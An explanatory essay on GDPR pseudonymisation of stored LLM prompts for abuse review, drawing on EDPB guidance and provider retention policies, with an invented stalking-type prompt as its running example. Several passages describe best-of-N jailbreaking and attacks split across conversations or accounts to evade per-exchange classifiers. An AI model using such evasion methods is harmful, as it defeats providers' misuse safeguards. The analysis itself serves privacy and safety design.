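# Reversible pseudonymisation under the GDPR and the review of cloud LLM prompts for misuse

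## Prompts, abuse monitoring and pseudonymisation: the background

Pseudonymisation means processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a particular person without additional information, which the organisation keeps separately and protects. A hospital laboratory does something like this when it files blood results under numbers while another office keeps a list that lets anyone who has it match the numbers to patients' names.

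Companies that run large language models in the cloud store users' prompts and the models' answers for abuse monitoring, in which software and staff check them for breaches of the company's usage rules. Reviewers look for fraud, stalking, help with weapons and similar misuse, but the logs also contain much that is unrelated to abuse. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and they paste in contracts and other people's emails. If the logs were reversibly pseudonymised, a reviewer could read a suspicious prompt while someone else kept the list linking pseudonyms to names.

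The main law here is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* describes a controller as the party that decides "the why and how" of processing, and a processor as one that acts on the controller's behalf. The provider of a model is normally the controller when someone uses its own chat app. If a bank builds a customer-service bot on that model, the bank is normally the controller, and the provider is its processor for at least some of the processing of the text.

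Much of the detail below comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national data protection authorities agree on common guidance. The two most relevant documents are drafts whose wording may still change, but both are good evidence of how the authorities read the definitions. The EDPB adopted *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) for consultation in January 2025 and was still working on them in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) followed in July 2026, with comments open until 30 October.

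### One prompt, from screen to log

Suppose that Petra Lang, an invented user, types this late one evening:

> My ex-husband Jonas Wirth has changed the locks at the bakery in Lindau where I used to work. How do I read the messages on his phone without him noticing?

Petra's app sends her prompt to the provider over an encrypted connection, along with a credential that identifies her account. The encryption ends on the provider's side because, in the ordinary set-up, the model needs readable text, and so does any classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as "possible stalking"). Encryption in transit therefore hides her prompt from someone listening on the network, but not from the provider.

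What happens next depends on the company. OpenAI's documentation for its programming interface (API) describes several kinds of stored data. Abuse monitoring logs may contain the prompt, the response and metadata derived from them, such as the classifier's output. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. Application state is the data a feature needs to keep working, such as a saved conversation that remains until the customer deletes it. System data, as OpenAI calls it, covers account information, billing, usage statistics and the profiles of people who use the service directly, and by definition contains no prompts or responses.

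So Petra's question may be stored in two places and her email address in a third, and these can be on different continents. If a customer selects European storage, OpenAI stores prompts and answers in Europe but may process and store system data elsewhere.

Storing the text and the account holder's identity separately is not enough to pseudonymise the data. An identifier still has to link the log entry to the account, or the provider could not close the account of a stalker it had found. If the reviewer can look up that identifier in the account database, the separation does not hide anyone's identity from the reviewer. Whether the data is pseudonymised depends on who can look up the identifier and on what else in the record could identify Petra.

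The provider's API customer is often a company. If Petra had typed her question into another firm's app, the provider might have seen only that firm's credential, perhaps with a user number that the firm had made up. Her name would have been in the firm's records, and the provider would already have had something close to a pseudonym.

Some customers avoid the log through zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual arrangement under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. OpenAI grants ZDR only on approval and makes approved customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for manual review if a scan detects possible child sexual abuse material in it.

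### Deleting, anonymising, pseudonymising and encrypting the record

Providers and their critics often use these four words loosely, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Here is what each operation would do to Petra's log entry.

| Treatment | What the log holds afterwards | Can a reviewer read the request? | Can anyone get back to Petra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | petra.lang@example.com, 23:52, and the full text | Yes | Yes, at a glance |
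| Deletion | Nothing | No | No |
| Anonymisation | "One request this month for covert access to a former partner's phone" | Only in outline | No, if the provider has done it properly |
| Pseudonymisation | U-4471, and "My ex-husband [P-1] has changed the locks at the bakery in [L-1]…" | Yes | Yes with the key, and perhaps without it |
| Encryption | A string of meaningless characters | Only with the key | Yes, with the key, which opens the text as well |

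Deleting prompts removes the exposure, but it also removes the evidence. Petra's question is ambiguous on its own. She may be planning to stalk her former husband, or she may be frightened of him and handling it badly. A reviewer would want to see what else the account had asked, but once the provider has deleted the earlier prompts, the reviewer can't tell whether, or how often, it had asked similar questions.

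The standard for anonymisation is higher than most people expect, because Recital 26 of the GDPR, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, excludes anonymous information from the Regulation. Under the EDPB's draft, the chance of identification need not be zero, but it has to be insignificant in reality. The first of the draft's three criteria is that the data contain no unique combination of attributes relating to a single individual. Longer records are more likely to fail this criterion, and free text such as prompts is likely to fail because two people rarely write the same paragraph. Data that fail may still be anonymous, but the controller has to analyse them further. Usually only a tally like the one in the table safely meets the standard. A tally can measure how common a kind of misuse is, but it can't be used to stop Petra. The EDPB also tells controllers to avoid words like "de-identified"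 where individuals are still identifiable, which would apply to a provider that only removed the email addresses from its logs.

With pseudonymisation, the reviewer reads the question more or less as Petra wrote it. Every record from her account carries the pseudonym U-4471, so the reviewer can also see, without knowing her name, that the same person asked about tracking devices the week before. The EDPB's pseudonymisation guidelines list this linking of records among the method's main advantages. They also allow specifically authorised people to reverse the pseudonyms in individual cases with singular circumstances, while most of the data stays pseudonymised.

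The re-identification key converts pseudonyms back to the original identifiers. It can be a lookup table with a row that pairs U-4471 with petra.lang@example.com, or a cryptographic key that software uses to recompute the address. The legal term "additional information" is wider and covers anything that allows someone to attribute the data to a person, including records that the provider never made and does not control. The EDPB gives social media posts as an example. The Lindau bakery's web page is another, and the provider cannot restrict access to it as it can to its own lookup table.

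Encryption is the most easily confused with pseudonymisation, because it is also one of the standard tools for making pseudonyms. If the provider encrypts only the account field, the encrypted address serves as a pseudonym, and a reviewer without the key can still read the text. If it encrypts the whole record, that reviewer can read none of it. The key to the account field reveals only the identity, while the key to the whole record reveals both the identity and the text. Both arrangements are used for prompts. OpenAI, for example, has an option under which it keeps customers' content in encrypted abuse monitoring logs and excludes that content from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

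The log remains subject to the GDPR for the provider under either technique. Pseudonymised data remain personal data even when another party keeps the additional information, and the EDPB adds that erasing the key does not by itself make them anonymous. The position is less clear for an outside reviewer with no access to the key, because the EDPB accepts in its later draft that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

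### Three ways a prompt record identifies people

Petra's record points to real people by three routes, and a design that closes one may leave the others wide open.

The account is the obvious route. It brings with it an email address and probably an IP address and payment details. These are direct identifiers and they sit in known fields, so software can replace them reliably. Replacing them does not make Petra nobody, though. To identify a person, in the EDPB's draft, is to distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, and a name is not necessary for that. One of its examples is an advertising company that knows website visitors only by pseudonyms derived from their devices. The visitors are still identifiable to the company, because it uses the pseudonyms to pick them out and choose their adverts. A provider that suspends U-4471 is doing much the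 same. (This cuts both ways. It keeps the log under the GDPR, and it also suggests that a provider can take some measures against an account without anyone learning whose it is.)

Replacing Petra's email address with U-4471 does not protect Jonas Wirth, whom the prompt mentions. He may have no account with the provider and may never have seen its terms, and if the request is what it looks like, he is the intended victim. The EDPB distinguished between users and the people they mention in comments that its chair, Talus (2026), sent to the European Commission on the search data that Google's parent Alphabet must share with rival search engines. The duty to anonymise in that case covers only the user who generated the data, and the GDPR still applies in full to other individuals whose data appear in the queries and results. Talus warned that the comments were highly contextual and might not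 transfer to other cases, but this distinction seems safe to apply here because it follows from the definition of personal data. Protecting Jonas means finding his name in the middle of a sentence, which is much less reliable than replacing a known field.

The last route to identification is what the writer reveals about herself. Even with the email address removed and Jonas and Lindau replaced by [P-1] and [L-1], the text still describes someone whose former husband has some say over the locks of a bakery where she once worked. Anyone from the town might recognise her. The EDPB uses the example of a street camera to show how ordinary facts can identify someone in combination. Many people in view wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. Details of other people or objects linked to the individual can also identify her, as can the way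 she speaks or writes. The draft mentions "the one with the northern accent", and the equivalents in a written prompt are spelling habits and pet phrases.

Linking records makes this worse. The EDPB points out that several records together contain more attributes to match against outside sources, so they may allow someone to attribute the data to a person where a single record would not. A stable pseudonym lets a reviewer notice a pattern of misuse, but it also links the writer's prompts to each other, and forty prompts from U-4471 will probably reveal a good deal about who she is. This risk remains whoever holds the key, because the reviewer doesn't need the key to learn about her from the prompts.

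The pseudonymisation guidelines use the term "pseudonymisation domain" for the people and systems that are meant to be unable to attribute the data to a particular person. The smaller that domain and the more restricted its access to other information, the less the controller generally has to alter the data. On that logic, a small team on locked-down machines, with no web search or account database, could read a fairly faithful version of Petra's prompt, while a large contractor's workforce with open internet access would need a much more heavily edited one.

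### Who holds the key

The closest official example to reviewing pseudonymised prompts for misuse comes from medicine. The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025), a plain-language summary of the guidelines, describes a company whose app gives advice on symptoms. The company's quality-control division checks the advice against medical guidelines and sees only pseudonymised data. In the rare case where a patient has received wrong advice and needs to know, the division sends the pseudonym and a message to another team, which has the full user information and notifies the patient.

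In abuse-monitoring terms, the quality checkers do masked review, which means examining records with pseudonyms in place of identities, and the other team does the unmasking, which means using the key to restore the identity behind a pseudonym. This division of labour carries over well, but the incentives differ. The patient consented to the quality checks and would be glad of the message, whereas a user whom a provider unmasks for suspected stalking may lose an account or face the police, and may be innocent. The medical team has little reason to look up more patients than it must, but a provider worried about missing a dangerous user has plenty of reason to unmask more users than necessary.

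Key custody, meaning the rules and technology that determine who holds the re-identification key and who can use it, is therefore very important here. The GDPR leaves the choice of holder fairly open. As the EDPB reads Recital 29, a controller may confine the effect of pseudonymisation to one part of its own organisation, so the holder could be another team at the provider. It could also be an outside body or the customer, or several parties could each hold a piece of the key. If the holder approves every request, users are about as exposed as before, but if it approves none, reviewers can recognise a stalker without being able to warn anyone. Is there a workable arrangement between these extremes, in which someone other than the reviewer holds the key, misuse remains detectable and most users remain unidentified?

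## Specify what misuse review needs from stored prompts

A provider needs to know what information in prompts its misuse reviewers use before it can decide what to hide from them. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have each published enough about their review procedures to work out most of this.

### How long three providers keep prompts, and who may read them

OpenAI may keep entries in its abuse monitoring logs beyond the default 30 days if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or someone else from harm. Besides ZDR, approved customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their text out of the log but lets features such as saved conversations store what they need. OpenAI can withdraw either arrangement for particular models. After written notice to a customer, it may also keep content its classifiers flag and have staff read it, if this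 is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". A customer who wants European storage must use ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or the encrypted log that staff do not normally read.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, among others, through its cloud platform Azure and runs its own abuse monitoring there. As Microsoft describes it, classifiers rate each prompt and answer for harmful content and its severity. Other software then scores the customer's overall pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it seems intentional. Repeated attempts to get round the safeguards raise the score. If the software flags something, a language model may review a sample of the prompts and answers, which the monitoring system does not store for that purpose. A person reviews them only when the automated review is unavailable or its result is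 too uncertain.

The reviewer is a Microsoft employee on a locked-down workstation who retrieves individual records by request number. Access is "just-in-time", meaning a team manager approves it when the reviewer needs it and nobody has standing permission to browse. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Microsoft does not state in its current terms how many days it keeps the records it sets aside for human review.

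Anthropic has the newest rule. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and outputs from what it calls Mythos-class models, its most capable, for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the change affects only organisations that previously had ZDR, because the company already stored the prompts of people on its consumer plans. The list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* had grown to six by November 2026: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and the same versions of Claude Fable, which is generally available. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the text automatically unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

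By default, no Anthropic employee can read these records. If automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. When the rule was announced, SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic would not train models on the data and that it expected storage to reduce false positives and expose complex attacks.

All three companies protect users mainly by restricting who can open a record and when. In these descriptions of their standard procedures, none mentions hiding the account's identity from the person who opens it. Pseudonymisation would therefore be an additional safeguard.

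### What one exchange does not reveal

Stored prompts can reveal misuse that a classifier misses when it checks each exchange as it happens. Anthropic's main example is best-of-N jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model past its safeguards, and in the best-of-N version an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations in the hope that one will work. If each variation had a 1 in 200 chance of getting through and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 500 would succeed is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. A classifier that judges each exchange alone has, by definition, missed the one that worked, but the hundreds of near-copies around it reveal the attack.

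An attacker can also split a task into parts that look harmless. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student of computer security might ask either question, so a reviewer has reason to look closer only after seeing both, and the person may still turn out to be a student.

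The parts can also be on different accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks over several sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not enough. OpenAI disagrees with Anthropic about who should hold the data but accepts this point. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's existing checks for ZDR customers judge each interaction individually, and that some serious risks may become visible only across several. I would normally discount a vendor's claim that it needs more data, but I give this one more weight because two competitors make it, and OpenAI did so while promising to store nothing.

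When an attacker steals a company's credential for a model, the provider attributes the attacker's requests to that company, even though the company has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals used a stolen credential for roughly three weeks. In another, a campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen credentials, which the attacker rotated so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners.

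A request to scan a network might be routine for a security firm and very odd for a dentist's booking service. To notice this, the provider needs some record of what the booking service normally sends. A month-long campaign lasts about as long as the 30-day window, so its earliest requests may be about to be deleted by the time anyone notices it.

The evidence that storage makes a difference in practice is weaker than the argument for it. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a company document, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or credentials against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Several attacks are limited evidence, and all but one of the cases in the company's misuse report involved older or less capable models that the June rule does not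 cover. Those cases show that attackers do these things, but not how many attacks the new rule has caught.

### Six requirements, and the identity each one needs

From these procedures and failures one can derive a list of what a reviewer needs. The table applies it to Petra Lang's prompt.

| Requirement | In Petra's case | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Readable content | Her question, with [P-1] in place of Jonas Wirth | Neither a real identity nor an account pseudonym |
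| Linkage over time | U-4471 asked about tracking devices last week | A stable pseudonym |
| Linkage across accounts | U-4471 and U-9020 pay with the same card, C-318 | Stable pseudonyms for the accounts and for what they share |
| A way to act on an account | Suspend U-4471 or send it a warning | A stable pseudonym that software can resolve |
| Evidence for an appeal | The flagged exchange and those around it | A stable pseudonym |
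| Identity in rare cases | A warning to the police that Jonas may be in danger | A real identity |

Readable content has to stay close to the original wording. The phrases that matter in Petra's prompt are "my ex-husband" and "without him noticing", and a summary such as "question about phone access" would lose both. Names usually matter less, except when the legality of a request depends on who owns the target. Breaking into a server is ordinary work for someone testing their own employer's security and a crime for most other people. A reviewer who sees [D-1] in place of the server's address can't tell which it is. Software with access to the account database could add a yes-or-no label showing whether the address belongs to the customer, which would reveal much less than showing the reviewer both names.

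Reviewers need to link a user's prompts over time, but a permanent pseudonym would let a reviewer who remembers U-4471 from March recognise her in September. Changing pseudonyms on the first of every month would make a campaign that runs from 20 June to 10 July look like the work of two people. One solution is to give each record two pseudonyms, each valid for 60 days, with start dates 30 days apart, so that any 30-day stretch falls entirely within the life of at least one of them. Microsoft treats recurring abuse more severely, which requires a longer record, but a count of earlier confirmed breaches would be enough, and the provider doesn't need to keep the old prompts.

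Account pseudonyms don't help with linkage across accounts, because each account has a different one. The provider also has to replace shared details such as payment cards, devices and IP addresses consistently, so that the same card always becomes C-318. The reviewer can then see that two accounts share a card without seeing its number. This is probably the requirement that reduces privacy most, because it also groups together a family that shares a card or an office that shares an internet connection. The requirement can't be met if the provider sees only the user numbers that other firms' apps assign, because user 52 at one firm is unrelated to user 52 at another.

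Reviewers can mostly act on an account without knowing the customer's name. A reviewer can enter "suspend U-4471", and software will find the account. The same software can pass a warning and the customer's email address to the mail server without showing the address to anyone. If a credential is stolen, the right response is to disable it and warn its owner, because closing the account would punish the victim. The log therefore needs a separate pseudonym for each credential so that the reviewer can distinguish the thief's requests from the customer's.

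Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026, so there were just over a tenth as many reversals as appeals. Not all of these bans depend on what somebody typed, because Anthropic can also ban people for using its service from unsupported regions. But a provider that bans this many accounts will still make many mistakes and needs to be able to find them.

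A reviewer can hear an appeal without learning who Petra is, because she can file it from her account and the software can attach it to U-4471. The reviewer does need the flagged text and enough of the surrounding text to judge what she meant. If Anthropic's automatic deletion also applied to flagged text, a user banned on 29 June for a 1 June prompt would find the evidence gone when she appealed in July, which is a good reason to exempt flagged text. Under OpenAI's planned ZDR monitoring, customers would instead investigate a decision using their own records and choose what to share. That should work for a bank with its own logs, but it is less useful to someone who has deleted her chat history.

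Only the last requirement needs a real identity. In the same six months Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. Investigators can do little with such a report unless it leads them to a person. There was about one report for every 750 bans. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one account can give rise to several reports, but the ratio suggests that a provider can do most of its enforcement without anyone learning a name. Threats to life and court orders would add more cases that need a name. How a provider should decide to unmask someone is a separate problem, but the list implies that it should rarely arise.

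### Could live checks or summaries replace the stored text?

Critics of retention can point out that a fair amount of this work needs no stored prompts. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. The software can do this as soon as the file arrives. A provider could also catch a crude best-of-N attack without storing any prompt text, by counting how many of an account's requests its classifiers had blocked in the past hour.

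Microsoft already runs a service like this. For customers approved for modified abuse monitoring, it stores no prompts for human review and relies on automated checks at the time of the request. It can still restrict a customer's access if those checks suggest severe or recurring abuse. But Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review, and it limits the option to customers "managed by a Microsoft account team or under an eligible program". A counter also fails against an attack split into innocent-looking parts, because no single part is bad enough to be counted.

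The best evidence for the critics is an exception Anthropic has made to its own rule. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications, while live classifiers continue to check all traffic. Anthropic would presumably not have allowed this if stored prompts were indispensable. However, the exception covers only organisations that Anthropic has assessed, and Anthropic can withdraw it if they misuse it. I read it as evidence that storage matters less when the provider knows its customer well than when the customer is an anonymous member of the public who has just signed up.

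The other proposed substitute is the aggregate summary, as in Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024. Clio used Claude to read conversations and note features such as the topic. Software grouped similar conversations, and Claude wrote a description of each group that left out private details. The system dropped groups that were too small, so analysts could study how people used the model without reading individual conversations.

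Clio was useful for safety work as well as research. It led Anthropic to a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce search engine spam. Only the pattern across accounts broke the rules, and checks on single exchanges miss this kind of misuse. The software found it without staff having to read the conversations one by one.

Clio is nevertheless a weak argument against storing prompts. It worked on stored conversations, so it reduced how much people read but not how much the company kept. The minimum group size, which protects the privacy of someone with an unusual problem, can also hide someone planning an unusual form of misuse. Someone who carefully builds one attack over three weeks may never belong to a group large enough to appear. A group description also can't settle an appeal, because the person appealing wants to know what she wrote that was wrong. Anthropic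 said at the time that it did not use Clio's output for automated enforcement. To remove the spam network, it had to trace the group description back to particular accounts, which is possible only if something still links the two.

Eighteen months after publishing Clio, Anthropic decided that it needed to keep 30 days of prompts from customers whose prompts it had previously not stored. Channel Insider quotes Anthropic's prediction that this would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic probably believes in the policy, since it expected customers to dislike it, though it could be wrong about how much the policy helps.

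Customers objected, and new designs followed within months. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September. In both, software looks for patterns across records that customers can keep in their own storage or lock with their own encryption keys. Both schemes still keep the text for a time, but they change who can open it.

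These schemes are for organisations, so they would not help Petra, who uses the provider's own app. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans and that the new system does not cover them either. The provider will still hold the log for people like her, but five of the six requirements can be met without showing a reviewer their names.

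## Test the design against the GDPR definition of pseudonymisation

A log is pseudonymised under the GDPR only if it meets the definition in Article 4(5), so keeping names from reviewers isn't enough by itself. PANELFIT's *Definition of Pseudonymization in the GDPR*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, splits that definition into two parts. The first part describes a result, which is that nobody can attribute the data "to a specific data subject" (the person the data is about) "without the use of additional information". The second part sets two conditions for that additional information. The controller has to keep it separately, and has to take "technical and organisational measures" so that nobody attributes the data to an identified or identifiable person.

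### The three elements, applied to a prompt log

The EDPB uses "attributing" data to mean establishing that it relates to a particular person, or linking it to other information that could identify them. This applies to the whole record, not only the pseudonym field. The mention of the bakery in Lindau is therefore a reason not to treat Petra Lang's log entry as pseudonymised, even after U-4471 has replaced her email address. Jonas Wirth's name is another, because he is also a data subject.

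The EDPB expects a controller assessing whether its pseudonymisation works to consider outside sources that it can reasonably expect to be available. A provider might argue instead that the bakery's web page is additional information, so the reviewer has not attributed anything "without" it. The wording just about allows this reading, but it would make the definition nearly worthless for free text.

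The second element is that the lookup table must be kept separately. The EDPB takes this to mean separately from the people whom the controller wants to prevent from attributing the data to individuals, so this element depends on who can open the table, not where it is stored.

If the controller keeps the original data, that data also counts as additional information. For example, if Petra's app saves her conversations so that she can scroll back through them, her sentence about the locks is also stored under her account. A reviewer with access to the saved conversations could search for that sentence and identify her. The provider therefore has to keep reviewers out of saved chats and backups as well as the account database.

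The third element is the measures that protect the additional information. The EDPB suggests separated networks, hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that use a key without releasing it), and vetted staff with specific authorisation. It also recommends logging each reversal and limiting how many the system performs in a given time. For a prompt log, such a limit would stop one employee from unmasking ten thousand accounts in an afternoon. Contracts can support these measures, but only if the controller can enforce those contracts effectively.

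### Recitals 26, 28 and 29

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. They don't bind anyone on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

Pseudonymised data remain personal data because of Recital 26, which counts all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. In *Breyer*, quoted in *The Data Protection Officer's GDPR Handbook* (Korff, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in reality. Looking up a bakery in a small town takes about a minute, so Petra's unedited prompt is far from that limit.

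Recital 28 describes pseudonymisation as a way to reduce risks and help controllers and processors meet their obligations. Its mention in the GDPR is not intended to rule out other measures. A provider can't use pseudonymisation to justify keeping prompts longer than it needs them.

Recital 29 matters most for key custody because it allows another team at the provider to hold the key. To encourage pseudonymisation, it lets a controller pseudonymise data within its own organisation and still carry out general analysis. In return, the controller must take the necessary measures, keep the additional information separately and indicate who is authorised.

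The recital doesn't specify to whom the controller should indicate the authorised people, or whether a job title is enough. A written list of named individuals is safer, because "the trust and safety department" could mean several hundred people, including the reviewers. The separation fails for any reviewer on the list.

### The EDPB's method, step by step

The EDPB's draft guidelines turn the definition into a procedure. For a prompt log it would go roughly as follows.

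1. Choose the objective. One possible aim is to let reviewers link an account's prompts without learning whose account it is. Another is to limit the harm if someone steals the log. The two need different designs, so the provider has to settle this first.
2. Define the pseudonymisation domain. For the first aim, it consists of the reviewers, their machines and whatever information they can reach. It leaves out the team that holds the key, even though both teams work for the same controller. For the second aim, it has to include thieves and also employees who act in their own interests.
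3. Transform the data. The provider removes direct identifiers or replaces them with pseudonyms, and decides which records should share one. The EDPB wants these sets of records to be as small as possible and prefers a new pseudonym for every transaction where the purpose allows it. Misuse review doesn't allow it, because reviewers need to see patterns. The overlapping 60-day pseudonyms described earlier are a compromise, and they are easier to justify than a permanent one.
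4. Protect the lookup tables and cryptographic keys. The controller decides who stores them, and may divide them between several organisations for extra security. If it uses cryptography, it also needs a plan for replacing an algorithm that becomes weak.
5. Deal with indirect identifiers, which the EDPB calls quasi-identifiers. These are details such as occupation or family status that identify someone in combination. The controller can remove them, or blur them, for instance by changing "the bakery in Lindau" to "a shop in southern Germany". It can also leave them in if the domain is small and closed enough.

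After defining the transformation, the controller has to assess the remaining risk that someone in the domain could attribute the data to a person, and establish that this risk is insignificant. For internal processing, the EDPB gives three more specific conditions. The people who handle the data must not be able to reconstruct what the controller removed. They must not be able to link the data to other data about the same person, unless the controller deliberately gave both sets matching pseudonyms. And they must not be able to use what they have learned to single the person out in another context.

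The last condition is the hardest to meet with prompts, because a reviewer who has read about the bakery can remember it after leaving the building. Locked workstations don't help with that, but choosing reviewers who live far from the users probably would.

The EDPB has not adopted a final version of these guidelines. It planned to close the consultation on 28 February 2025 (EDPB (2025)), then extended it to 14 March. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025) expected the final text later that year, but in November 2026 the EDPB's page still showed only the consultation version. Inside Privacy points out that the guidelines are on the work programme for 2026 and 2027 but were also on earlier ones. For now, a provider designing a log has to work from the draft.

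### An attack log that an outside team reviews

The example in the EDPB's draft that most resembles a log under review comes from computer security. A company runs several web services, including an online counselling service whose users may reveal things, such as paedophilia, that could expose them to serious violence if they became known. After an attack on its systems, the company wants an outside incident-response team to examine its logs, which include the queries that set off its firewall.

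The company runs its live security checks on the original traffic before preparing the log. It uses a secret key to turn IP addresses, access tokens and login details into codes, and removes any that would be too easy to guess. It also cuts the content of the queries into fragments, which reveal nothing about a user except that one of their queries contained them. The outside team is the pseudonymisation domain. The additional information is the key and the original log, which both stay with the company.

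The team can still link entries by time, source and destination, and so follow an attacker through the log. If it needs a real IP address, it has to ask the company, and it may ask only for addresses that are clearly linked to the attack and not to legitimate users. The company uses a one-way function, which is hard to reverse, but it can still find the address by using its key and the original log to recompute the codes and see which address matches.

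The EDPB concludes that the team can no longer attribute the data to specific people, except possibly those involved in the attack. The company and the team may count this in their favour when they weigh their interests against the users' interests.

Much of this carries over to prompts. The request for a real IP address is an unmasking request, with a threshold that Petra's single ambiguous question wouldn't meet. But the comparison doesn't hold for the fragments. A security analyst can often recognise an attack from a scrap of code, but "read the messages on his phone" might come from a worried parent or someone who repairs phones. Misuse reviewers need something close to the original wording, so the provider has to show far more of the text than the company does. The favourable conclusion rests partly on the use of fragments, so a provider can't simply apply it to a log of whole prompts.

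### Three designs for the same log

Suppose a provider wants to hide identities from the reviewers and is choosing between three designs. The table shows whether each design meets the three elements of Article 4(5).

| Design | Can a reviewer attribute the data without the key? | Separate keeping | Measures | Pseudonymised for the reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names swapped for codes | Often, from the text | Possible | Can't make up for names left in the text | No |
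| Free text treated as well | Rarely, if the treatment works | Possible | Essential, above all no web search or account lookup | Yes, if the remaining risk is insignificant |
| Whole record encrypted | No, but can't read it either | Ends when the reviewer gets the key | Protect the stored copy | No, once it is readable |

The first design is what many people mean by pseudonymisation. Utrecht University's guidance for researchers, *What are pseudonymisation and anonymisation?*, describes the usual practice of replacing names with codes and storing the links in a separate key file. It calls this good practice but warns that it may not meet the GDPR's definition, because it ignores indirect identifiers.

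The design fails for an ordinary prompt log because people put direct identifiers into their prompts, for example when they paste in CVs or sign the letters they want corrected. If one prompt in a thousand contained its author's full name, a log of ten million prompts would include ten thousand that identified their authors outright, even to a team that couldn't search the web. The best defence of the design is that a small, closed-off team can't look anything up, so the details in the text do no harm. The EDPB accepts that argument for indirect identifiers if the risk is insignificant. The design might therefore pass for a narrow service whose users can only choose from a menu.

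The second design can qualify as pseudonymisation. The provider replaces names, blurs or removes details that could identify someone, and shows the result to a small team that has no other source to match it against. Whether the design qualifies depends on how much identifying information this treatment misses, so the provider has to measure that regularly. Talus asked the European Commission to closely monitor the measures it had proposed for search data once they were in use, and prompts usually contain more text than search queries.

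The EDPB's examples suggest that it is cautious about individual text. In one, a hospital sends treatment data to its billing analysts but leaves out discharge letters and the records of notorious cases. In another, a web shop removes entries such as clothing printed with words that the customer chose. A provider can't leave out the prompt, because the reviewer has to judge it. The second design therefore qualifies less clearly than these examples do, and the provider should expect to justify the details it leaves in.

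The third design is harder to classify. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Pseudonymization (Article 4(5) GDPR)* treats encryption as in substance a form of pseudonymisation, as long as a key can make the data readable again. This fits the wording of Article 4(5), because a person without the key can't attribute the record to anyone. But Article 32 lists pseudonymisation and encryption as two measures, and Recital 29 describes pseudonymisation as still allowing general analysis, which is impossible on a string of meaningless characters.

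Whether the log counts as pseudonymised makes little difference to misuse review. It arguably does for a storage technician or a thief without the key, but not for a reviewer, who has to open the whole record to do any work.

A provider can combine the second and third designs. It encrypts the stored records and gives the reviewers' software a key that decrypts only the treated text. It encrypts the link between U-4471 and Petra with a different key, which the reviewers never receive.

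### Objections to the draft, and some replies

Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, considers the draft guidelines a step in the right direction but finds some of their definitions confused. The EDPB explains attribution as establishing that data "relate to" a person. In her view, that is a separate question about whether a record describes a person or something else, such as a machine, and pseudonymisation doesn't affect the answer. She would define attribution as determining that someone is identified or identifiable from the data available within the domain.

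Stalla-Bourdillon also objects to the definition of a direct identifier as something that distinguishes one person from all others. A pseudonym does that too, so on this definition U-4471 would be a direct identifier and pseudonymised data would always identify people directly. She proposes two separate properties. An identifier is distinguishing if it is unique, and available if someone trying to identify the person could obtain it. U-4471 is distinguishing but not available to a reviewer who has no access to the table. The bakery in Lindau may be both. These properties are more useful than the definition for judging a prompt log, because they show why a unique code can stay in the record when an ordinary-looking detail must be removed.

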